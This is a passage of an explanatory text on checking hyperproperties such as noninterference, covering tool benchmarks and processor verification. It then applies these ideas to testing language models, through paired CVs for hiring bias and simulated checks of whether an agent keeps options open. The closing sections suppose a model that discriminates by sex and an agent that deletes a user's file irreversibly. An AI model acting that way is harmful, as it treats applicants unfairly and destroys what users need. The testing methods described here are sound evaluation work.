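For observational determinism, she has to search pairs of states. For generalized noninterference, she follows two runs r and s and keeps a list of all the states a suitable third run t could have reached by now. If the list is ever empty, no such run exists and the requirement fails. In the copying program, let r be (1, 1) and s be (0, 0). The third run needs h = 1 and o = 0, and no state has that label, so the list is empty after one step.

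These lists can be any set of states, and a system with 1,000 states has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets. In the worst case, the searches compare as follows:

| Requirement | What the inspector searches | Number for 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Always possible | states | 1,000 |
| Observational determinism | pairs of states | 1 million |
| Generalized noninterference | pairs of states, each with a set of states | about 10³⁰⁷ |

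Each further alternation of quantifiers adds another exponential, though in practice most of the sets never arise. Finkbeiner reports that if the diagram is a tree, as when it stores a finite collection of recorded runs, the memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size, however many alternations the formula has.

Even an amount of computation proportional to the number of states can be too much. A program with 40 one-bit variables may have 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion.

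Branching-time hyperlogics need a small change to the method. Finkbeiner (2021), in *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains that an algorithm for HyperCTL* must track the exact state of each copy, not just its label, because a new path may branch off from that state. He also gives the first algorithm for the more expressive MPL[E], but no algorithm can exist for HyperQCTL*.

### What current tools can check

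*OmegaHyper* compares six tools on 120 published benchmarks. Each run used a laptop with 16 GB of memory and had a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The size of a benchmark is the number of states that all its copies can reach together.

| Result | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two proofs of generalized noninterference | about 10¹⁴ states each | 73 and 84 seconds |
| Largest system with a violation that some tool found | about 10³⁰ states | about 1 second |
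| Three true requirements that no tool could prove | about 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ states | none finished |

The tool OmegaHyper produced the two proofs. They involve three copies of a system, so if the copies are equally large, each has only tens of thousands of states. HyperLasso found the violation in the much larger system because it looks for a short counterexample and doesn't need to explore everything. *HyperQB* (2021) introduced another tool that searches only up to a chosen length. If such a search finds nothing, a longer counterexample may still exist, unless the system always stops within that length. OmegaHyper decided 37 benchmarks that none of these bounded tools could, and 34 of them required a proof that no suitable run exists at any length.

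In one benchmark, three threads share a secret PIN and a public result. For every run in which each thread keeps getting its turn, there should be another run with a different PIN and the same final result. In the version with three-bit numbers, the last bit of the final result is 0 exactly when the PIN is 001, so a run with that PIN is a counterexample. OmegaHyper found one in 0.7 seconds. A tester who could only restart the program could never be sure that no run with another PIN would end with the same result.

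Dong, Wang and colleagues also apply self-composition to realistic hardware in *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, using BOOM, a processor that can execute instructions out of order. They run two copies with the same public inputs and different secrets, and check that both copies complete instructions at the same times. If they do, an observer who times the processor learns nothing about the secrets. The first property they check concerns programs that use only instructions considered safe.

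A standard model checker had not finished after 24 hours, even on a small version of the processor. Dong and colleagues found that over 70 percent of the facts it had tried to prove in the first hour concerned how a single copy works rather than whether the two copies agree. They therefore replaced many components with simplified ones that preserve how information flows but omit most of the computation. The simplest kind requires two copies of a component to give the same output if they have the same history of inputs. Where it isn't obvious that the real components fit these simplified descriptions, separate proofs confirm it.

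With these changes, the proof for the largest version, MegaBOOM, took 15 minutes and 24 seconds. VeloCT, the tool presented in *H-Houdini*, had needed up to 199 minutes to verify versions of BOOM. A second property covers instructions that the processor starts before it knows whether they are needed. With a defence that holds back the data these instructions load, the proof of this property for MegaBOOM took 2 hours and 51 minutes. Dong and colleagues could prove a more efficient defence secure only on a cut-down version of the processor. That proof took 12.5 hours and needed extra assumptions supplied by hand.

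### Trained AI models

A language model has a state diagram in principle. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text so far determines the probability of each possible next token. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can search the diagram the way an inspector would search a small program's, and people who want to know how a model behaves mostly have to run it.

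If the labels record the whole text, the history fixes the model's state, so a tester can return to any point in a conversation by supplying the same text again. An observer who can only restart a system can't do this. Supplying the text doesn't restore the surroundings of a model that acts as an agent, though. A file the model has deleted stays deleted unless the tester has also saved a copy of the computer's state.

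A paired-input test gives a model two inputs that differ in one attribute. For example, a tester may send a hiring model the same CV twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. This is a test for violations of noninterference, with the applicant's sex as the secret input.

If the model always picks the most likely token, its output is a function of its input, and a single test pair with different decisions refutes noninterference. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it may give different decisions even for two identical CVs, so the tester has to run each version many times and compare the decision rates.

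Suppose the model invites the man in 120 of 200 runs and the woman in 90 of 200. The rates are 0.60 and 0.45, and their difference is about three times its standard error of 0.05. This is strong evidence, though not proof, against probabilistic noninterference, but it is not evidence against generalized noninterference, which requires only that the same decisions be possible for both. A model that samples its tokens usually gives every token some probability, so it can meet that requirement while strongly favouring one group. For the same reason, we learn little from the fact that such a model could always still produce a given answer.

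The result also doesn't refute every kind of fairness. Demographic parity depends on the CVs that men and women actually send, but the tester chose the CVs in this test herself. Changing the name doesn't test counterfactual fairness either, because the rest of the CV stays the same.

If the model is deterministic, the tester should check each pair as well as the average, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs shows a difference, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such pairs would. But noninterference forbids even one difference, and a model that discriminates only when a CV mentions a particular club would pass the test if no CV in the sample mentioned it.

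To test whether an agent keeps options open, a tester can run it in a simulated computer and save the whole simulation after each action. From each saved state, she looks for a way to reach an outcome the user cares about, such as restoring a deleted file. If she finds one, she has proved that the option is open in that state, but the agent may close it in states she hasn't visited. If the simulation is small enough to search completely and she finds no way to restore the file, she has shown that restoring it is not always possible in the simulation. This may not hold on the user's computer, which might, for example, keep a backup that the simulation leaves out.
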